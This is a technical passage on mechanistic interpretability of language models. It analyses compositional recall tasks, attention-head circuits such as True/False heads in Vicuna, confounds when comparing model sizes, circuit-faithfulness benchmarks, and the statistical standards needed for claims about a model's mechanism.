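$$s = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

For Llama-3-70B, this gives about 39% of completions and 36% of yes/no questions. Among the ten models, completions still look harder only for GPT-4 (49% and 54%). The estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the difference in the table comes from guessing.

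Comparisons between models also need some care because the scoring rules differed. A Llama-2, Llama-3 or Yi model got credit for a completion if it gave the right answer a probability above 33.3%, even if it gave another answer a higher probability. The GPT models had to generate the right answer.

Accuracy fell as more relations changed from "same" to something else, and fell further with negation. On completions with both relations replaced and a negated last sentence, every model for which Ni and colleagues report this breakdown scored below 40%, including GPT-4. In one such item, Frida Kahlo owns a biro and Meryl Streep a telephone, and the model has to say what the artist's missing object is used for. The answer is "communicating". Another is

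`John has an apple. Mary has a dog. Tom has a lemon. So the boys don't have a kind of`

with the answer "animal". Both items suggest only two answers, so a random choice between them would be right half the time. If many of the hardest items are like this, a score below 40% is worse than guessing, and the models were probably drawn to the answer they should have ruled out.

The errors support this. Ni and colleagues read 100 wrong completions each from GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, across all difficulty levels. In 79 of GPT-4's errors and 88 of Vicuna's, the model had correctly applied the right relation to the wrong object, for example by answering "fruit" in the last item. Answers unrelated to any object in the prompt were rare (none for GPT-4 and six for Vicuna), so the loose logic of the negated items probably didn't lower the models' accuracy much.

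GPT-4's other 21 errors were synonyms of the right answer, such as "pet" for "animal". If the sample is typical, counting such synonyms as correct would raise GPT-4's score on completions from 66% to about 73%.

Word order mattered less than the relations did. Ni and colleagues compared four models on word order and reported gaps of 12% to 17% between the best and worst orders.

### Whether the gap grows with model size

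Ni and colleagues also report that the compositionality gap widens in larger Llama models, which they take as a sign of a fundamental deficiency. They measure the gap by comparing average scores on different tasks. The simple tasks are single facts ("Papaya is a kind of") and lookups with "same" for both relations, and the hard tasks are completions with both relations replaced. The gap was 43% for Vicuna-7B, 44% for Vicuna-33B, 50% for Llama-3-70B and 43% for GPT-4.

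According to the paper's text, these numbers are the ratio of the simple-task average to the hard-task average. That can't be right, because the ratio would be above 100% whenever the simple tasks were easier. They are more likely to be relative drops:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on hard tasks}}{\text{accuracy on simple tasks}}$$

For instance, scores of 90% and 50% would give a ratio of 180% and a relative drop of 44%. The paper also reports an 84% gap between attention weights that are all below 0.7, so at least that gap must be relative.

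A gap of this kind can appear even if a model combines facts perfectly. Suppose it recalls each fact 90% of the time and finds the right pair 90% of the time. A hard item needs two facts and one lookup, so if the errors are independent, the model scores 0.9³ = 73%. The gap is then 1 − 0.73/0.90 = 19%, even though all the errors were in individual steps. Press and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions for which the model knew both facts.

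Guessing also limits the gap in weak models. If guessing gives about 33% on the hard tasks, the gap can be at most about 45% for a model that scores 60% on the simple tasks, and 65% for one that scores 95%. The gap could therefore widen as models improve, even if larger models are no worse at combining facts.

These figures are weak evidence that the gap grows with size, and they don't establish that size is the cause. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-33B are the most similar of the four models, and their gaps differ by one percentage point. Nearly all of the increase comes from Llama-3-70B, which is from a later generation of Llama and differs from the Vicuna models in training as well as size. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and the same gap as Vicuna-7B. Llama-3-8B would have been a better match for Llama-3-70B, but Ni and colleagues give no gap for it.

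### Tracing a large model

To find out how a model solves the tasks, Ni and colleagues chose Vicuna-33B, which was accurate enough to study and small enough to afford. It has 60 layers with 52 heads each, or 3,120 heads in total. Patching every head separately would have taken too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)^\top \, \nabla_a L$$

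Here $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement, and $L$ measures the change in the model's output. A single gradient can be misleading when the output doesn't change linearly, so their version averages gradients at several points between the two inputs.

They worked backwards from the output. At each important head, they chose by hand whether to trace its query, key or value, and they left minor branches out of the published diagrams. Another researcher might therefore have drawn a somewhat different circuit.

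The traced circuits come from eight tasks, all of which Vicuna-33B already solved with high accuracy. In each task, the query repeats a name from the prompt, and at most one of the two relations is replaced. The circuits therefore show how the model solves easier items, and it may use other attention heads for the hardest ones.

### How the model judges a statement

Take the small example again, now as a yes/no question that ends in "animal". Heads in the early and middle layers gather information at two places:

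- At "animal", one head finds the matching object, the dog. An earlier head has already copied Mary's name to "dog", so "animal" now holds information about a dog that belongs to Mary.
- At the last "Mary", one head finds the first Mary and another brings in the dog, so this position also holds the pair of Mary and dog.

Heads in layer 14 then compare the two. "Animal" supplies the query and "Mary" supplies the key, and because both describe the same pair, the heads attend from "animal" to "Mary" and write a signal that the statement is true. Ni and colleagues call these True heads and identified two of them, 14.18 and 14.46 (layer.head).

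If the statement ends in "fruit", the model's representation of that word comes to encode the apple and John, while its representation of "Mary" still encodes Mary and the dog. The pairs don't match, and two False heads, 14.0 and 15.51, become active instead. In either case, a later head carries the signal to the end of the prompt, where an MLP in layer 36 helps turn it into "Yes" or "No".

The comparison depends on both query and key composition, since earlier heads supply both sides. It also follows the relational loop, in which the last sentence links Mary to "animal" directly and the rest of the prompt links them through the dog. The True heads respond when the two links agree.

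### How the model completes a sentence

If the same prompt ends with "So Mary has a kind of", there is no "animal" to check. The model completes the loop in four main steps:

1. An induction head brings information about the dog to the last "Mary". This is a broader kind of induction head than the usual one, since the dog doesn't have to come directly after the name.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
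3. A further set of heads uses it to attend to "dog" itself. Ni and colleagues call these pre-predicting heads.
4. Predicting heads, mostly in later layers, also attend to "dog" and write "animal".

Which heads make the prediction depends on the relation. Head 26.23 predicted the countries of cities, head 25.2 predicted the uses of things, and a group of three heads predicted the categories things belong to. Many of the heads in the earlier steps were the same in all three tasks. The model therefore finds the object in a partly shared way but uses separate heads to recall facts about it.

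The solved example in the prompt also affects the circuit. Head 14.18, one of the True heads, responds to the example's correct statement. Another kind of induction head carries that signal from the example to the end of the prompt, where the signal helps activate the heads in step 2. In the negated tasks, the False heads respond to the example instead, and their signal activates a different set of heads for step 2. The same heads thus help judge statements in one task and choose a procedure in another.

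In the traced negated tasks, the prompt ends with a sentence such as "So Mary does not have", and the answer is "apple". One head links the last mention of Mary to the first. This helps other heads attend to the remaining name, John, and pass it to the end of the prompt, where the last heads use it to find the answer. A head that attends to the word "not" also contributes.

### Forcing heads to attend to the right place

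Ni and colleagues then compared the easiest tasks, where both relations are "same", with the hardest, where neither is. On the hardest tasks, the induction heads put 84% less attention on the right object, and the pre-predicting heads put 75% less. The heads that carry the signal from the solved example attended to the right place more than on the easiest tasks. This suggests the model determines what kind of answer to give but has trouble finding the object, which fits the errors described above. However, the induction heads were identified on tasks that repeat a name. When an item uses "the girl" instead, different heads may find Mary, and these measurements would miss them.

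To test whether poor attention causes the errors, the researchers corrected it in two ways. In the strong intervention, they set a head's attention weight to 1 on the expected position and 0 everywhere else. In the weak intervention, they searched the model for the head whose attention came closest to the expected pattern and copied its attention weights. The table gives the results, in percent, of correcting all the selected heads in Vicuna-33B.

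| Task | Vicuna-33B, unmodified | Weak intervention | Strong intervention | Llama-3-70B, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 62.1 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| Negated completions | 37.8 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 37.5 |
| Yes/no questions | 70.2 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 77.9 |

(Vicuna-33B scored 62% on yes/no questions in the main comparison, so this experiment probably used a different selection of tasks.)

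Negated completions improved most. Without intervention, Llama-3-70B did no better on them than Vicuna-33B, despite its much larger size and newer training.

Correcting only the pre-predicting heads achieved nearly the full gain, with 71.2% accuracy on ordinary completions and 62.8% on negated ones. Correcting only the earlier heads gave 64.5% and 43.9%. Ni and colleagues suggest that the earlier heads are too far from the output to have a strong effect. Another, simpler reason is that pointing the pre-predicting heads at the right object supplies the result of the lookup, so the model only has to do the last step. Even then, it got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so finding the object can't be its only difficulty.

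The success of the weak intervention is poor evidence that the model had found the object itself. Ni and colleagues meant the intervention to use only information that the model already has, and they take its success as a sign that the model can attend correctly but does so in heads that don't feed the circuit. However, they needed to know the right position to choose the best-matching head, so this intervention also gives the model outside help. Among thousands of heads, some may well attend to that position by chance.

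### Heads that respond to true and false statements

The True and False heads are the paper's most distinctive finding. Ni and colleagues plotted the heads' activity on 96 yes/no items and found that it separated true statements from false ones well. They also found such heads in two smaller Vicuna models, five in Vicuna-7B and six in Vicuna-13B.

They then intervened on three yes/no tasks. When the correct answer was "Yes", they made the True heads attend as expected and switched off the False heads. They did the reverse when it was "No". The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

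| Model | Countries of cities | Kinds of things | Uses of things | Average gain reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 → 77 | 72 → 97 | 42 → 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-13B | 89 → 100 | 64 → 81 | 81 → 95 | 14 |
| Vicuna-33B | 95 → 100 | 92 → 100 | 86 → 92 | 6 |

The gains for the two larger models agree with the text. For Vicuna-7B, the three gains average 23 percentage points instead of 17, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

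The larger models had fewer errors left to correct, so their smaller gains don't necessarily mean that these heads matter less in them. The intervention removed about 58% of the errors in Vicuna-7B, 64% in Vicuna-13B and 70% in Vicuna-33B. The gains show that the heads' signal influences the answer in all three models, but not that the models became better at the task, since the intervention used the correct answer to decide which heads to activate.

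Ni and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment to measure how much the answer depends on that signal. They took 330 yes/no items that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly and activated the wrong heads. Of 118 "Yes" answers, 63 changed to "No", and of 212 "No" answers, 68 changed to "Yes". Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, so the heads affect the answers, but most answers stayed the same, so the model must have other ways to reach them.

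The 330 items came from a random sample of 500. If the sample was split about evenly between "Yes" and "No" answers, the model got only 47% of the "Yes" items right, compared with 85% of the "No" items. It probably leaned towards "No", which an average score would not show.

Finally, they tested whether the heads respond to truth outside GAR. They recorded the activity of the four heads in Vicuna-33B and trained a small neural network to predict from these four numbers whether a statement was true. One dataset was Stanford Natural Language Inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the pairs labelled neutral. The other was Geometry of Truth, a collection of true and false statements, many about facts such as which country a city is in.

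The four numbers gave 87% accuracy on the first dataset and 86% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. Vicuna-33B scored 97% and 90% when it answered the questions directly. The result on the second dataset is more surprising because its statements come without a passage to check them against, so the heads can't simply be comparing two pairs from the prompt, as they do in GAR.

Ni and colleagues conclude that the heads represent an abstract notion of true and false. The transfer results support this less strongly than the interventions on GAR do. The small network was trained separately for each dataset, so the same activity might not mean "true" in every dataset. They used only four of the twelve Geometry of Truth sets and left out those with negation or with "and" and "or". They also didn't compare these heads with four arbitrary heads from the same layers, or test whether changing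 the heads' activity on these datasets would change the model's answers accordingly.

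## Comparing model sizes, and what a solved task can still show

On Generalized Associative Recall, nearly all of the apparent growth in the compositionality gap came from one large model that also belonged to a newer generation. Many comparisons of small and large models are similarly confounded, because a larger model usually has more layers, wider vectors and more attention heads, and often more training data and different fine-tuning. These differences can affect a compositional task in separate ways. For example, extra layers allow more dependent steps in one pass, whereas extra data may only make each step more reliable.

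### A four-layer model that succeeded where a three-layer model failed

A study of Python docstrings shows how misleading a difference in depth can be. Researchers searched Python code for predictions that a small four-layer model without MLPs got right much more often than a similar three-layer one. The clearest case was the list of arguments in a docstring, the description that follows a function's first line:

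```
def f(load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be `files`. With random argument names, the four-layer model was right about 75% of the time.

The researchers used activation patching to trace how the model found the answer. At the end of the prompt, a previous-token head and an induction head fetch `size`, the argument described last. In the first line of the function, two heads pass `size` forward, first to the comma and then to `files`. Heads in the last layer match the two copies of `size` and output `files`. Each chain has three dependent steps, including the final match, so three layers should be enough.

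The researchers later called it a coincidence that only the four-layer model had learned the task. Three-layer models with MLPs could do it, and the researchers expected that a wider three-layer model without MLPs could too. The original models had a width of 512 and were trained on 22 billion tokens, of which only about 4 billion were Python. The three-layer model may therefore have failed for lack of data or capacity rather than depth.

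How the researchers chose the task made such a coincidence more likely. Even two models that differ only in random starting weights will each learn some patterns the other misses, and a search for large differences will find those patterns. To attribute a difference to depth, researchers would have to choose the task first and then train several models at each depth.

Differences in training can also outweigh large differences in size. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. One test required no factual knowledge. The prompt listed four short strings labelled A to D, and the model had to give the letter of the one that matched a string in the question. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance.

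*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test. The prompt says that a box is brown, then asks for its colour and gives four labelled options. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model scored 100%. The questions differ, but this result makes it unlikely that choosing the right letter takes tens of billions of parameters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data.

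Models in families such as Pythia all train on the same data, which removes one difference between them. But depth, width and the number of heads still usually change together. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers can train small models from scratch and vary only the number of layers. They also need to tune the learning rate for each model, because in associative recall the learning rate alone could determine whether an architecture succeeded.

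### How a steady gain can look like a new ability

Suppose that a task needs $k$ steps, and that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$. The model gets the whole task right with probability

$$A = p^k$$

The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Success rate of each step | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 64 | 11 |
| 90 | 90 | 81 | 35 |
| 95 | 95 | 90 | 60 |
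| 99 | 99 | 98 | 90 |

If a smaller model gets each step right 80% of the time and a larger model 95%, they score 11% and 60% on the ten-step task. Someone who saw only the ten-step scores might think the larger model had an ability the smaller one lacked.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar case about large language models in 2023. They argued that many reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scores, such as whether the whole answer is right, and that the same models improve gradually on measures that give partial credit. One reply is that partial credit may have little practical value, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Another is that some jumps remain even on measures that give partial credit.

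The Chinchilla results support the second reply to some extent. On the string-matching test, Lieberum and colleagues also measured the loss, which would reveal even a small rise in the probability of the right letter. For the two smaller models, the loss matched a random choice among four letters ($\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats). These models had learned to answer with one of the letters, but not to pick the right one, so the scoring rule can't explain why they failed. But the test covered only three model sizes, so the improvement between 7 and 70 billion parameters may still have been gradual.

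Testing several chain lengths helps distinguish the two explanations. If errors simply accumulate, one value of $p$ should fit every length. On k-hop induction, the three-layer model of Sanford and colleagues had an error rate below 1% at two hops, which implies a success rate of at least 99.5% per hop. Accumulated errors would leave it at least 96% accurate at eight hops. Instead, its error rate rose quickly after two hops, as we would expect if it had too few layers for longer chains. This check works best when guessing rarely succeeds, because lucky guesses make $p$ look too high on long chains.

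### Baselines, sample sizes and the form of the answer

Chance accuracy depends on how researchers read a model's answer. With four options, it is 25% if they compare only the model's scores for the four letters, but it can be much lower if the model may write anything. Mueller and colleagues let models generate their answers freely, and GPT-2 small got 6% on their coloured-box questions, probably because it often wrote something other than one of the letters.

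A test can also miss some of a model's knowledge because of the answer format. Lieberum and colleagues scored the Chinchilla models on MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions, by comparing either the letters or the full texts of the four answers. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% by letter and 32% by text, while the largest got 68% and 65%. The smaller model thus had some relevant knowledge that it could not express as a letter, so the letter scores alone would exaggerate the difference in knowledge between the two models.

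The largest model sometimes scores lowest. On Mueller and colleagues' test of indirect object identification, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 71%, while GPT-2 small scored 92% and the small Qwen model scored 99%. This may be due to the scoring rather than the lookup, since "John gave an apple to" can also continue with "his" or "the", but only the name counts as correct.

Small samples add random error. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

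$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At the chance accuracy of 25%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points on the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, so a score of 32% is clearly above chance. On 100 questions the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the same score could be luck. Generalized Associative Recall has only eight examples for each completion task, which gives a standard error of up to 18 points, so its averages over many tasks are much more reliable than its results on individual tasks.

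Researchers also have to compare models under the same rules about written reasoning, because writing out the steps greatly raised scores on two-hop questions about stored facts. When models write out their steps, the text holds the intermediate results, so the comparison can't show how many steps each model performs internally.

### What a solved task is good for

A task that every model solves is of little use for ranking them. If a model answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Two models with error rates of 1% and 0.1% will differ by less than one error on average over 100 questions.

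In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models on four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. By the end of training, all the models except the smallest, with 70 million parameters, tended to perform about equally well. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster. On indirect object identification, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

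But a solved task is also the best place to trace a circuit, since a reliable behaviour gives the researcher something definite to explain. Mueller and colleagues argue that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model does the task well. The formula they use to score a circuit helps to show why:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to an altered one. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit patched from the altered prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully patched one and 2 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8 = 75%. A model that can't do the task may give nearly the same result for both prompts, in which case the denominator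 is close to zero and the ratio means very little.

### Scoring the methods that find circuits

The formula comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues built to compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, the coloured-box questions and school science questions. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for each component, and the benchmark tests them partly on private prompts.

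Faithfulness can exceed 100%. In the example above, a circuit might leave out some heads that work against the right answer and reach a logit difference of 6, which gives 10/8 = 125%. Whether this is good depends on what the researcher wants to know, so the benchmark uses two measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it can keep a share $k$ of the model's connections. The first measure rewards circuits that do well on the task, while the second penalises any difference from the full model, even when the circuit does better. The benchmark approximates both measures from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections.

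The best-performing methods either estimated the effect of patches from gradients or trained a mask to select the important connections. In a later competition, researchers did particularly well by combining several methods and by removing components whose effect was unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

The benchmark also compares methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result. Distributed alignment search did best. It learns directions in the activations such that swapping the values along them between prompts changes the answer as expected. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way to split activations into more readable features, did no better than the raw activations.

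Nobody knows the true circuit in a real model, so high faithfulness does not show that a method found it. Mueller and colleagues therefore include a fifth model, which they trained to contain a known circuit. With this model, they can check directly whether a method picks out the right connections.

### Circuits in small and large models

If larger models solve simple tasks the same way small ones do, researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. At many points in training, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

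They examined indirect object identification in most detail. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that John occurs twice.
2. Other heads pass this information to the end of the prompt.
3. A last group of heads uses it to favour Mary over John.

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The smallest model did not use one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name, but the steps were otherwise similar.

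The individual heads were less stable than the steps. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that helped with the year task lost that function just as another head took it over. Accuracy barely changed, so a list of important heads may soon be out of date even if the description of the steps still holds.

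Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the year task and between 0.6 and 0.72 for the other three. The evidence is fairly weak because it seems to rest on only six models. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the year task's correlation does.

Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, so the similarity between small and large models may not hold on those tasks. They also studied only one family of models.

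Lieberum and colleagues studied a task that small models of the same family could not do. Their 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers of 64 heads, 5,120 in total. They chose six MMLU topics on which it did particularly well because they expected this to make the circuit easier to find. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct answer letter. Patching the activations of all 45 components from a question with a different answer into the original run changed most of the model's answers to the new letter.

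The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. They depend on earlier heads that move information about the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The later heads use that information in their queries, so this is query composition in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small.

This account is incomplete. When random letters replaced A to D, a simplified version of these heads' queries and keys still recovered a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads did not seem to help at all. The heads therefore respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the specific letters. The results of patching single components were also sometimes hard to reconcile. The two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller effect once patching included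 their influence on later layers, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

### Making a solved task harder

If every model solves a task, the simplest remedy is to add steps. In k-hop induction and variable assignment, a single setting controls the number of steps. A researcher can trace the circuit at a number of steps the model handles reliably, then compare models at numbers where some fail. The text should stay the same length throughout, because some models lose accuracy on longer lists even when the answer takes only one lookup.

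More distractors make guessing less useful, but they also make each lookup harder. If accuracy falls, the model may be having trouble finding the first item rather than trouble combining the two steps. Researchers can check this by measuring the compositionality gap only on questions where the model gets each single step right.

Researchers can also require the model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning first. This often lowers accuracy well below the ceiling without changing the task, and it tests the internal computation the task was designed to detect. But the model may still use shortcuts. Researchers also need to turn off any hidden reasoning and check that the model answers immediately.

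### Scoring the mechanism as well as the answer

None of these changes guarantees that a model reaches the right answer by the expected steps. GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects using a chain of attention heads across several layers. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs can solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly. A two-layer model with one head per layer did about as well, but it passed information from the first layer to the second. A perfect score on the symbolic task therefore doesn't prove that heads in different layers work together.

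To distinguish such models, researchers have to test the mechanism itself, and those tests need standards too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They prove that no number is enough if another mechanism, for which the claim is false, would give the same results in every experiment. In one example, two small networks gave the same output for every input, so behavioural tests could not tell them apart. A researcher who recorded a single internal unit could do so, with odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials.

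For language models, they tested claims such as "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer". They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and swapped the outputs of a chosen set of heads between the two runs. The set counted as sufficient if the model then preferred the other answer in more than 90% of cases.

The number of swaps needed depends on how far the true success rate $\mu$ is from the threshold $\tau$. For a single set of heads and an error probability of $\alpha$, the average number of swaps is at least

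$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 90% and an error probability of 5%, a set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 180 swaps, while one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. The audits of GPT-2 models and a small recurrent network took 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

The usual method is to test many sets on the same batch of prompts and report any that pass. The more sets a researcher tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. He et al. found that when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their procedure, which corrects for the search, produced no such false claims in 3,600 audits.

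They then applied it to seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the main test of each claim, they recorded the claim and predicted how many swaps the test would take. They established 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted range. Showing that no smaller set of heads was enough took many more swaps, up to about 300,000 to rule out every pair of heads in a model.

Neither size nor accuracy predicted how many heads three models from the same family needed to carry the answer when naming a country's capital. All three were at least 99.9% accurate, but the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three heads, while the one with 1.5 billion needed exactly two. The number of heads also describes only part of the mechanism. In the GPT-2 experiments, for example, the swaps took place only at the last token, so they identified heads that deliver the answer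 but not heads that performed earlier steps.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A statistical guarantee shows that a patch reliably changes the answer, but the patch may put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. In the prompt `k 7 m 2 t 9 m`, an early head marks each digit with the letter before it. If we patch only the mark on the 7 to "preceded by m", both the 7 and the 2 carry that mark, which can't happen in a prompt with three different letters. If the answer changes to 7, we may only have learned how the later head behaves when two digits match. Patching both marks from a prompt with the letters swapped avoids this problem.

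Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied a more serious version, in which a patch activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. They added such pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any prompt in the test. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers to them do not change. A patch can push $x$ further in that direction and switch the unit on. To find out whether a successful patch depended on the planted pathway, the researchers turned the pathway off and checked whether the answer changed back.

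Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. Its training rewards any direction that changes the answer, whether or not that direction is part of the model's own mechanism. In one task, models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways produced unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the search's successes came mainly through them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to less than 5%.

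On the "he" or "she" task, checking whether the patched activation looked unusual would not have revealed the problem, because the misleading patches were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were, according to the usual measures of distance. Liu and Chen instead restrict every later MLP unit to the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This distinguished misleading patches from genuine ones well when individual units left their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, although comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models.

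In unmodified models, ordinary patching looked much safer. When Liu and Chen replaced the whole activation at one position, none of the successful patches relied on units outside their normal range. For the other standard methods, the share was at most 0.8%. The main exception was a restricted form of distributed alignment search, which appeared to depend on out-of-range units for about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

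These results can't rule out hidden pathways in unmodified models. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the misleading patches when individual units behaved unusually, but less than 3% when only their combination was unusual. The check also restricted only MLP units at the last position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. In most of the tasks described here, the dependent steps are in attention heads.
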